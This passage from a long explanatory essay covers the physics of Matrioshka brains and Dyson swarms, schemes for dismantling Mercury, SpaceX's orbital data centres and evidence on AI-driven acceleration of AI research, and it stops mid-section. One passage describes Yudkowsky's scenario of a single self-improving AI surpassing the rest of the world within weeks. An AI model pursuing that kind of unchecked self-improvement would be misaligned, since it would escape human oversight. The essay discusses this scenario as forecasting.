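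If the engines are imperfect, adding an inner shell reduces the total computation, because the energy passes through two of them in turn. Wright modeled such engines by replacing the Carnot efficiency with 1 − (T/Tₛ)^m, where m is 1 for a perfect engine and smaller for a worse one. By a standard estimate, m is 1/2 for an engine that has to take in and give off heat at a reasonable speed. At that value, an inner shell at 1,000 K would reduce the operations of a shell at the Earth's distance by about 18 percent.

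Wei Dai, another member of the Extropians' mailing list, had come close to this objection in 1999. He called the Matrioshka design "highly inefficient" and suggested that the main computer should never erase bits but should send them to the cold edge of the civilisation, or to black holes, to be erased. Bradbury answered that his layers radiated heat only outward and so did not pollute one another. That answers the complaint about neighbouring layers overheating, but it doesn't explain why anyone should erase bits in the hot layers at all. Bradbury found the idea of using black holes very interesting but suspected it was easier said than done.

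Wright pointed out one case in which the nested design could still help, when its computers use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit. Friction or electrical resistance might then determine the energy needed for each operation, and that energy might be the same at any temperature. The number of operations would depend on how much work the engines could extract. Each layer turns the energy it uses back into heat, and the next layer can use part of that heat to do more work. Wright calculated that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could together do work at 3.6 times the rate at which the star gives off energy. An infinite number of shells between the same temperatures would reach 5.4 times that rate.

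In our solar system the practical gain would be smaller. A 10 K shell would have to be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The three warmest shells would fit inside Neptune's orbit. Together they would do work at a rate of 2.2 times the Sun's output, compared with 0.93 times for a single shell at the Earth's distance.

Bradbury's machine probably qualifies for this exception. In July 1999, he estimated its capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the whole human population. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, that is around 10^41 operations a second, and Wright's limit is hundreds of thousands of times higher. Even at 10^17 operations a second per brain, the limit is more than 20,000 times higher. Bradbury's computers would therefore use far more energy than Landauer's principle requires, so the layers might roughly double their output. His figure of 30 percent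 for a single layer also assumes technology that falls short of ideal, since an ideal layer could turn 93 percent of the starlight into work. As the processors improved, the builder would have less reason to keep the inner layers.

Wright's calculation also leaves out Bradbury's argument about materials. Wright assumes that matter can compute equally well at any temperature, whereas Bradbury wanted to find a use for every element in the solar system. If the supply of suitable materials limited the machine more than the supply of energy did, layers at several temperatures could still make sense.

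### Can de Garis's artilects run without heat?

De Garis expected far more from much smaller machines. He imagined a hand-held artilect that stored one bit on each of a trillion trillion atoms and could switch each atom in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). He put its speed at roughly 10^40 bit flips a second, although his figures give 10^39. If every flip erased a bit at room temperature, 10^40 flips a second would release about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His asteroid-sized artilect, at 10^52 flips a second, would exceed the limit for a Sun-powered shell at the Earth's distance by a factor of nearly 100,000, and the 2.7 K ceiling by a factor of several hundred.

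De Garis knew that ordinary circuits packed this tightly would explode. His solution was reversible computing, which doesn't erase information. He wrote that it "does not generate heat" and would therefore allow computers of any size, so his figures for both artilects depend on it.

The speeds alone do not break any law of physics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated the maximum speed of a computer from the speed of light and the constants of quantum mechanics and gravity. A system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) distinct states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a kilogram of matter with all its mass available as energy, that is about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The hand-held artilect is tens of billions of times slower. But Lloyd's ultimate computer would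 be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, and anything made of ordinary atoms faces a much tighter limit. Sandberg noted that above about 10^15 changes a second, the rate de Garis had assumed for his atoms, the energy in each change exceeds the energy of molecular bonds.

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's minimum energy loss by keeping enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs. Adding 3 and 5 to get 8 loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. Keeping the 3 alongside the 8 makes the step reversible. A long calculation done this way fills the memory with leftovers, which the computer can't erase without losing that energy. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found that it can instead copy out the final answer and run the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. He proved that this works for any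 computation, with a modest amount of extra time and memory. Bradbury added that the extra circuits would make chips larger and signals slower.

Bennett's method removes the heat that comes from erasing bits but leaves the heat from friction and resistance. These losses shrink as a reversible circuit runs more slowly, but they vanish only if it runs infinitely slowly. De Garis wanted a computer that produced no heat at the highest speed that atoms can withstand. His hand-held artilect would stay within 100 watts only if each bit flip lost no more than 10^-38 joules. By Sandberg's account of the quantum limits, a femtosecond flip needs at least 10^-19 joules to stand out from random noise, so the device would have to recover all but one part in 10^19 of that energy on every flip. Thermodynamics doesn't forbid this, but de Garis gave no reason to think anyone could do it.

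Some erasure is also unavoidable, because correcting an error replaces any of several wrong states with the one right state, which destroys information. Wright pointed out that even a reversible star-sized computer would have to dissipate kT ln 2 of energy for each error it removed, so its ability to get rid of entropy would still limit it. Sandberg was more hopeful because errors caused by heat become much rarer in the cold. They occur at a rate proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds a bit in place. For a barrier about as strong as a molecular bond, cooling from 300 K to 75 K lowers this factor from around 10^-11 to 10^-42. Cosmic rays, however, would flip bits at any temperature.

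New information causes a similar problem. A computer that records data about the world can't uncompute that data, because it can't run the world backwards. Eventually it has to erase some of that data or run out of memory. A computer that took in no new data could avoid this, but de Garis's artilects were supposed to explore the universe.

Sandberg's sketch of a computer called Zeus shows how much reversible computing might achieve. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across, somewhat heavier than the Earth, at a temperature of 4 K. It could perform up to 10^49 operations a second on 10^10 watts, about the output of ten large power stations. That power would be enough for only 2.6 × 10^32 erasures a second, or one for every 40 quadrillion operations. Zeus wouldn't need a star, and it would be faster than any shell at the Landauer limit in the table above.

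The better reversible computing works, the less reason there is to capture a star's whole energy output, which weakens the case for Bradbury's machine. But Sandberg's design still needs more than a planet's worth of carbon, so reversible computing would not remove the demand for matter.

### How long would one thought take?

Wright's formula counts operations but not the time the parts would spend waiting for messages from one another. The crossing times in the table above are for messages sent straight through the middle, and messages sent along the shell would take longer.

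Sandberg calculated the ratio of a system's signal delay to the time its parts take to change state. The ratio is about 1 for a human brain, because a signal crosses it in about the time a neuron takes to fire, and about 3 for the internet. In a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a signal between two distant processors would take 660 seconds on average. If each processor changed state every picosecond (10^-12 seconds), the ratio would be nearly 10^15, so a processor would go through hundreds of trillions of steps before its message reached another.

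A person's brain acts as a whole within a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays began to slow it. One that ran a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. A mind that used the full width of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be about 10,000 times slower than a person whenever it needed all its parts. A thought that takes us one second would take it nearly three hours, or three and a half days if the shell were at Neptune's distance.

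That need not stop it from being one mind. Sandberg pointed out that people already work on several timescales. Fast local circuits pull a hand away from a flame before the person is aware of it, and the person tends to believe the movement was a conscious decision. A very large mind could have many more levels, with fast regions doing nearly all the work and a slow top level that would not notice its own slowness. Bradbury planned something similar, with layers that send most of their messages inward, where the distances are shorter.

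The delay matters most when every part of a calculation depends on every other part. A shell would be well suited to simulating a billion separate people, since each simulation could run in one place, but a single long chain of reasoning would gain almost nothing from processors on the other side of the Sun. Bradbury remarked that the structure of the human brain suggests that communication may matter more than computation, in which case a cluster of cold, planet-like computers with much less total capacity might be better. A builder who wanted quick, unified thought would therefore keep the machine small. Building for total capacity would mean accepting regions that work alone for so long between messages that they might develop different goals.

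## Could planets be taken apart to build it, and how fast?

Taking a planet apart would break no law of physics, and the Sun gives off enough energy in about 80 minutes to take Mercury apart. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that self-copying machines could do it in 31 years. That is probably much too fast for a whole planet, because the machines would melt, but a very light swarm would need only a few large asteroids. The harder requirement is an industry that can copy itself without people, which nobody has built.

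### The energy needed

To take a planet apart, a builder has to lift every piece of it against the gravity of the rest. The total energy this takes is the planet's gravitational binding energy. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, it is

U = 3GM²/(5R),

where G is the gravitational constant. The formula gives these values:

| Body | Binding energy (joules) | Time in which the Sun gives off as much |
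|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10^25 | 0.2 seconds |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 | about a week |
| Jupiter | 2 × 10^36 | 170 years |

Real planets are denser in the middle, which raises the figures slightly. In 1960, Dyson estimated 800 years of sunlight for Jupiter, but he included the energy needed to rearrange the material.

Lifting one kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, the energy in a quarter of a litre of petrol. But Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, so dismantling it would take about three billion years at humanity's present rate of energy use. The Sun produces more than enough power, so the difficulty is collecting it and delivering it to the planet.

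### The plan for Mercury

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why no aliens have reached us. They calculated that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could send probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of its star's energy output. To show that humans could build such a swarm, they worked out how to dismantle Mercury, drawing on an unpublished analysis by Bradbury.

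In their scheme, machines mine rock on Mercury and an electric launcher throws it into space. Factories turn it into solar collectors, which beam power back to the planet so that the machines can mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface;
- a third of the sunlight that hits the collectors arrives at Mercury as usable power;
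- a tenth of that power lifts material, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost;
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre;
- five years pass between mining the material and having a working collector in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. Since each collector takes five years to make and place, most of the swarm would still be under construction when the planet disappeared. The swarm would be finished after about 36 years.

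### How the doubling time changes the answer

A doubling time follows from Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, although they did not choose one. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting material. That is enough to lift the rock for another square metre in less than three days. The five-year delay therefore limits growth far more than the energy supply does. Each collector can lift the material for nearly 700 more in that time, and the swarm settles into doubling about every eight months. Using up Mercury takes nearly 50 doublings.

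Changing only the delay gives the following results:

| Delay before a collector works | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 months | 8 to 9 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 31 years |
| 10 years | 14 months | about 56 years |

The starting size matters much less, because a builder who began with a thousandth of the panels would need only ten more doublings, or about seven more years. But if the machines took two years to double, the job would take nearly a century. The slowest case in the paper's sources is a 500-tonne self-copying space probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. At that speed, fifty doublings would take 25,000 years.

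### Would the machines melt?

None of these estimates accounts for heat. In the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman pointed out that power sent to Mercury mostly turns into heat there, and that a small planet has little surface from which to radiate it. If Mercury received the Sun's entire output, its surface would reach 97,000 K, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K.

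Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs less than the Sun's whole output, but it would still produce far more heat than Mercury could shed. If only a tenth of the power lifts material, the total energy needed is 1.8 × 10^31 joules. Spread evenly over the last four years, that is more than 10^23 watts. To radiate the waste heat, Mercury would have to glow at about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Storing the heat inside the planet wouldn't work either, because it comes to nearly 50 megajoules per kilogram, several times what it takes to boil rock.

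The fastest possible time follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction f of the power lifts material and the rest becomes heat at the surface. If the surface has area A and can stand a temperature T, then

time = (1 − f)/f × U/(σAT⁴),

where σ is the constant in the radiation law from the last section. For Mercury this gives:

| Surface temperature | f = 10% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
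| 1,000 K | 120,000 years | 13,000 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K (rock melts) | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 1,500 years | 170 years | 18 years |
| 4,000 K (every known material melts) | 470 years | 53 years | 6 years |

These times exclude about the first two decades, when the swarm is still too small for heat to matter. They are also based on a constant surface area for the planet. Accounting for its shrinkage as the work goes on would make each time about two-thirds longer.

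The middle column follows thequantummilkman, who assumed that half of the power does useful lifting. The left-hand column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's own figure of one-tenth. That is too pessimistic, because most of the other nine-tenths goes into processing, and factories in orbit could do much of that and radiate the heat there. The ground would still have to shed the waste heat from receiving the power, digging and launching. Armstrong and Sandberg noted that electric launchers could in theory be almost perfectly efficient, but they assumed 50 percent for launching their probes. To dismantle Mercury in 31 years with its surface at 1,000 K, a builder would have to turn about 99.8 percent of the delivered power into lift.

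The blog post also considers some ways around the problem. Refrigerators would not help, because their hot ends could melt too. A catapult could throw rock a few hundred metres, and a satellite passing low over the surface could catch it, so that most of the heat would end up in the satellite. Pushing on one side of the planet with light would eventually spin it apart, but that would take the Sun's entire output for more than a decade, so the builder would need a finished swarm first.

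Some readers of the paper raised a different objection, that no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun's surface. This is true, and it would limit the power mirrors could deliver to Mercury to about 5 × 10^21 watts. Sandberg replied that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and beam the power to the planet as microwaves, giving off their waste heat in space. This does avoid the limit, just as a welding arc powered by solar panels can be hotter than the Sun's surface.

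Sandberg largely agreed with his critics about the melting problem. He accepted that waste heat might slow mining that was too concentrated in one place, and said he had come to prefer much lighter collectors and many separate mines in the asteroid belt. He thought nobody would need to mine Mercury under that plan.

### How much material a swarm needs

Sandberg's lighter collectors are foils so thin that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity. To work, they must weigh around one gram per square metre, almost 4,000 times less than in the 2013 design. A complete shell at Mercury's distance would then weigh about 4 × 10^19 kilograms, which is less than 2 percent of the mass of the asteroid belt, or about a twentieth of the mass of Ceres.

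Small bodies are also much easier to keep cool. For a given density, binding energy grows as the fifth power of a body's radius, while the area that radiates heat grows as the square, so the shortest time needed to take a body apart without overheating it grows as the cube. If half of the power goes into lifting material and the surface is at 1,000 K, taking apart all of Ceres would take about 15 years, Mercury about 13,000, and the Earth about 250,000, though the Earth would become uninhabitable within a tiny fraction of that time. Sunlight is about 50 times weaker in the asteroid belt than at Mercury, but collectors closer to the Sun could beam power to the belt.

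The heat objection rules out the 31-year timetable for dismantling a whole planet, but it doesn't defeat the case for a Dyson swarm. A Matrioshka brain is harder to build because it needs processors and radiators as well as foil. If those weighed as much per square metre as the collectors proposed in 2013, a single shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take 1.1 × 10^24 kilograms, more than three times the mass of Mercury and nearly a fifth of the Earth's. Whether a builder needs planets depends largely on how light a computer and its radiator can be.

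### How far to trust calculations like these

Armstrong and Sandberg called their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They admitted that the first question is much easier to answer than the second, so they assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task that someone can perform. An acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure and then makes more acorns, so a self-copying factory is possible in principle.

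The method has had successes. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives two. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three satellites above the equator to relay signals around the world, about 19 years before it happened. Epoch AI warned that it had picked these examples to make its point and that a full list, including failures, might look much worse. Drexler's mechanical computers may be one of those failures, since nobody has built one more than 30 years after he proposed them.

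Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were right about what was possible, and their success didn't depend on getting the date right. Each of their ideas also needed only one new kind of machine, while the Mercury scheme needs a whole industry, from mines to chip factories, that runs by itself on another planet. The scheme is good evidence that physics allows a swarm, but its 31-year estimate assumes that someone already has that industry.

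The industry would also have to be almost completely self-sufficient. If even one millionth of the Mercury swarm's mass had to come from Earth, perhaps as computer chips, that would be more than 100 trillion tonnes of cargo. Armstrong and Sandberg thought it plausible that a major government could already set up a small mine on Mercury that launched material to a factory in orbit. That may be true, but a small mine supplied with spare parts from Earth would be much easier to build than one that can make all its own parts. Sandberg has said that his main difficulty is planning how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment.

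### How fast could robots build more robots?

According to Epoch AI, forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It cites the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably have spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI found it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated AI research, but saw no good reason yet to think that enough clever workers could build any technology in a couple of years. It suggested that researchers choose a specific technology, state what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimate how long the work would take.

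Epoch AI could think of only one person who had done this publicly, the physicist Damon Binder. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (Binder, 2026), he designed a solar power system for an economy with unlimited robot labour. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre, roll out across the ground and last only a year. Thin panels take little energy to make, and a long life is no use to an industry that replaces itself every few weeks. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to build it, compared with about a year for today's solar panels. After adding the factories and the delays in supplying them, Binder found that the system could double in ten days to a month.

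At one doubling a month, 50 doublings would take about four years. But Binder's figure is a limit only on energy production. He thought complicated products such as robots and silicon chips could take longer and were harder to reason about from first principles. Parts of his design also suit only the Earth. The batteries need air, for example, although collectors in constant sunlight would not need batteries.

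Binder's estimate for the whole economy is a better guide to an industry that has to make everything. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and assumes that robots do all the work. Such an economy could double its output about once a year using existing methods. Mercury has no fossil fuels, and without them each doubling would take closer to two years. At these rates, a Mercury industry would need 50 to 100 years for 50 doublings, even if heat were no problem.

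Better methods could speed this up. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally builds with atomic-scale machines. Growth gets faster at each stage. But Binder doubted that nanotechnology would help as much as people expect with systems that must store power or send it long distances, because its batteries and cables would obey the same physics.

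All of these estimates start from an AI that can already do any job a person can. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair. Binder's figures do show that doubling times of months or a few years need no exotic technology, so decades is a reasonable guess for a light swarm once industry is fully automated.

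### Data centres in orbit

The satellites now in orbit have roughly one square kilometre of solar panels in total, while a complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of 2.8 × 10^17 square kilometres. Most of these satellites belong to SpaceX's Starlink network, which has around 10,000, and the recent ones carry about 100 square metres of panels each.

SpaceX has nevertheless said that it is heading for a full swarm. On 30 January 2026, it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million satellites as data centres for AI. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they use,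 and a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star. In the rest of the sentence, which Fortune (2026) printed, SpaceX also promised AI services for billions of people and a future for humanity on several planets. The application covers only orbits around the Earth, up to 2,000 kilometres high.

The commercial argument is more modest. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cited the abundant sunlight in orbit and the possibility of cooling computers by radiating their heat into space. The company's first design, AI1, is 20 metres tall and 70 metres across, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026) put its computing power at 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, with up to 110 square metres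 of radiators. If both faces of the radiators shed heat, they would run at about 60 °C at peak load. Each satellite therefore has enough surface to shed its heat, which Mercury's miners, working on a far larger scale, did not.

The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked it to waive the usual deadlines. The company must still launch one satellite by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). If it only just met the second deadline, it would then have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day for two years. The approval came with other conditions (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*), and the satellites may fly no higher than about 1,000 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).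 None is in orbit yet. In August, Schock (2026) reported in *Starmind AI1* that Elon Musk expected the first prototypes in 2027 at the earliest.

Other companies, including Google and Blue Origin, have similar plans. Deccan Chronicle's *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026) reported that such projects had multiplied since the previous year. The start-up Starcloud put a satellite carrying a single Nvidia data-centre chip into orbit in November 2025, and it raised another $250 million in August 2026, according to Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026).

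According to Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, SpaceX's design had grown by October to more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels per satellite, about 20 percent more than the International Space Station has. A million of these satellites would collect about 250 gigawatts, which is more than 80 times the power of Armstrong and Sandberg's starting array but some 50 doublings short of the Sun's output. The swarm would not grow by itself, because people would have to build every satellite on Earth and launch it by rocket.

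## Could an AI improve itself to the point where this matters?

An AI could probably improve itself to the point where this matters, but nobody knows how quickly. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and one leading company, Anthropic, seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. Whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research depends largely on one number, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. A published guess puts it between 0.5 and 2.

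### From Good's argument to a growth rate

Good expected an intelligence explosion because a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. His argument leaves out how much better each new machine is and how long each design takes. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. The machine would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent better than the original.

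Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fills this gap with a growth model. Software efficiency doubles when AI can do twice as much useful thinking on the same chips. The model's key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the work by the number of researchers gives

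time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long and progress slows. The next table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

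| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

The model with r = 2 can't hold indefinitely, because it gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half months, and software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips. As the software approaches that limit, r must fall towards zero. Forethought saw no good reason to think the limit lies just above human ability, since people are presumably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible.

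A slowing process can also produce large gains before the slowdown matters. With r at 0.7, efficiency would still grow about thirtyfold in the first year.

### What is r?

The estimates come mostly from Epoch AI, which compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. It estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

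Forethought raised these figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because they leave out new abilities and better ways of using an AI after it has been trained. It then lowered them to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing quickly, and the model assumes that computing power stays fixed. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and either is large enough to move r across the threshold.

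In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and their estimates also fell on both sides of 1. They thought an explosion was hard to rule out but found serious problems with the data, because nobody has good measures of research effort or its results. Counting researchers, for example, gives a newcomer the same weight as the inventor of a major technique. The range from 85 years to about three months is uncomfortably wide, given how much the answer matters.

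### What could slow it down

When AI speeds up only part of the research, the rest soon determines the pace. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).

Even an infinitely fast AI that did 80 percent of the work would make research only five times as fast, so a large increase in one activity can be a misleading sign of how much research has sped up. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined a report that researchers at Anthropic were producing eight times as much code. The increase in code alone was not enough to tell which of two possible explanations was right. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code being of little use without more of everything else, or it might have sped up coding much less, with the extra code being very valuable.

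The most important bottleneck may be the computing power needed for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre would produce ideas faster than they could test them. Forethought pointed out that more efficient software also makes experiments cheaper, and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some methods may work only on a large scale. And if each increase in computing power has made new improvements easy to find, those easy improvements would run out once computing power stopped growing.

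Training a leading model may also take several months, and an explosion could hardly proceed by weekly doublings if every new generation had to wait that long. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of building larger models. In Forethought's example, a thirtyfold gain lets them train a model three times as fast and still make it more powerful. Forethought expected training time to delay an explosion, not prevent it.

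More chips would help with all of this, and AI could help to design them. Historically, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or five times for AI chips, though Forethought warned that these figures may be too high. But building the factories and filling them with some of the most precise machines in the world still takes years, so hardware would add to an explosion much more slowly than software.

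Physical experiments are a smaller problem for AI research, most of which takes place inside computers, than they would be for other work the AI tried to do. An AI designing a new alloy for a radiator might think of a thousand candidates in a second, but it would have to make some of them and see how long they lasted. Better simulations and well-chosen experiments could reduce the number of tests, but neither would make the metal wear out faster.

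The last bottleneck is judgement about which questions are worth asking, which results to believe and when to give up. AI is easiest to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and research judgement isn't one of them. If people still had to supply that judgement, they would limit the pace of research however fast the rest of the work became.

### One project or the whole economy?

A fast explosion could still happen in two very different ways. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about them on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Much of the later disagreement comes from that exchange.

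Yudkowsky thought the intelligence explosion could be local. A single project might build an AI that improved its own thinking, used each improvement to find more, and surpassed the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution, since our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, yet only humans have been to the Moon. A few changes to the design of a mind, which evolution had to find blindly, can apparently have enormous effects.

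Hanson thought the growth would be spread across the economy. In his view, progress usually comes from many small innovations, and most of those any one firm uses come from others. A company with a better AI would sell it, buy other people's improvements and lose secrets to its rivals, so everyone would speed up more or less together. He also explained the human example differently, arguing that people got ahead of chimpanzees because they could share what they learned, which let knowledge build up over generations.

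Hanson also thought change could be fast. He noted that the world economy grew far faster after the invention of farming, and faster again after the Industrial Revolution. After another such jump, it might double every few weeks or months instead of every 15 years. The two could therefore have agreed on the speed of the explosion and still disagreed about who would drive it. In Hanson's view, a single project would have to outgrow everyone else combined, including all its suppliers.

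The model with r doesn't settle this dispute, because it treats AI research as one process with one stock of chips, and those chips could belong to a single company or to the whole world.

### How much of the research can AI do?

The usual measure of what AI can do alone is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same ones, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

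In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a person's working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028.

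The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so recent doublings probably represent more progress than some of the early ones.

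Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse on two tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

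OpenAI has data on real research, which is messier. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

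By METR's definition, those figures imply a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of what METR found. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at a stricter standard, 80 percent success, and found that extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since a colleague's request often assumes unwritten knowledge. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over three days of research and expect it to be completed. But OpenAI's own figures doubled or nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only on benchmarks.

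People still make most of the big decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work by mid-August, but very little of it was high-level planning. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

AI agents have done badly at more independent research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

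These are small studies, and new models appear every few months. Still, the results suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research, a bottleneck that Good's argument leaves out.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Completing tasks matters only if it makes AI improve faster. The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

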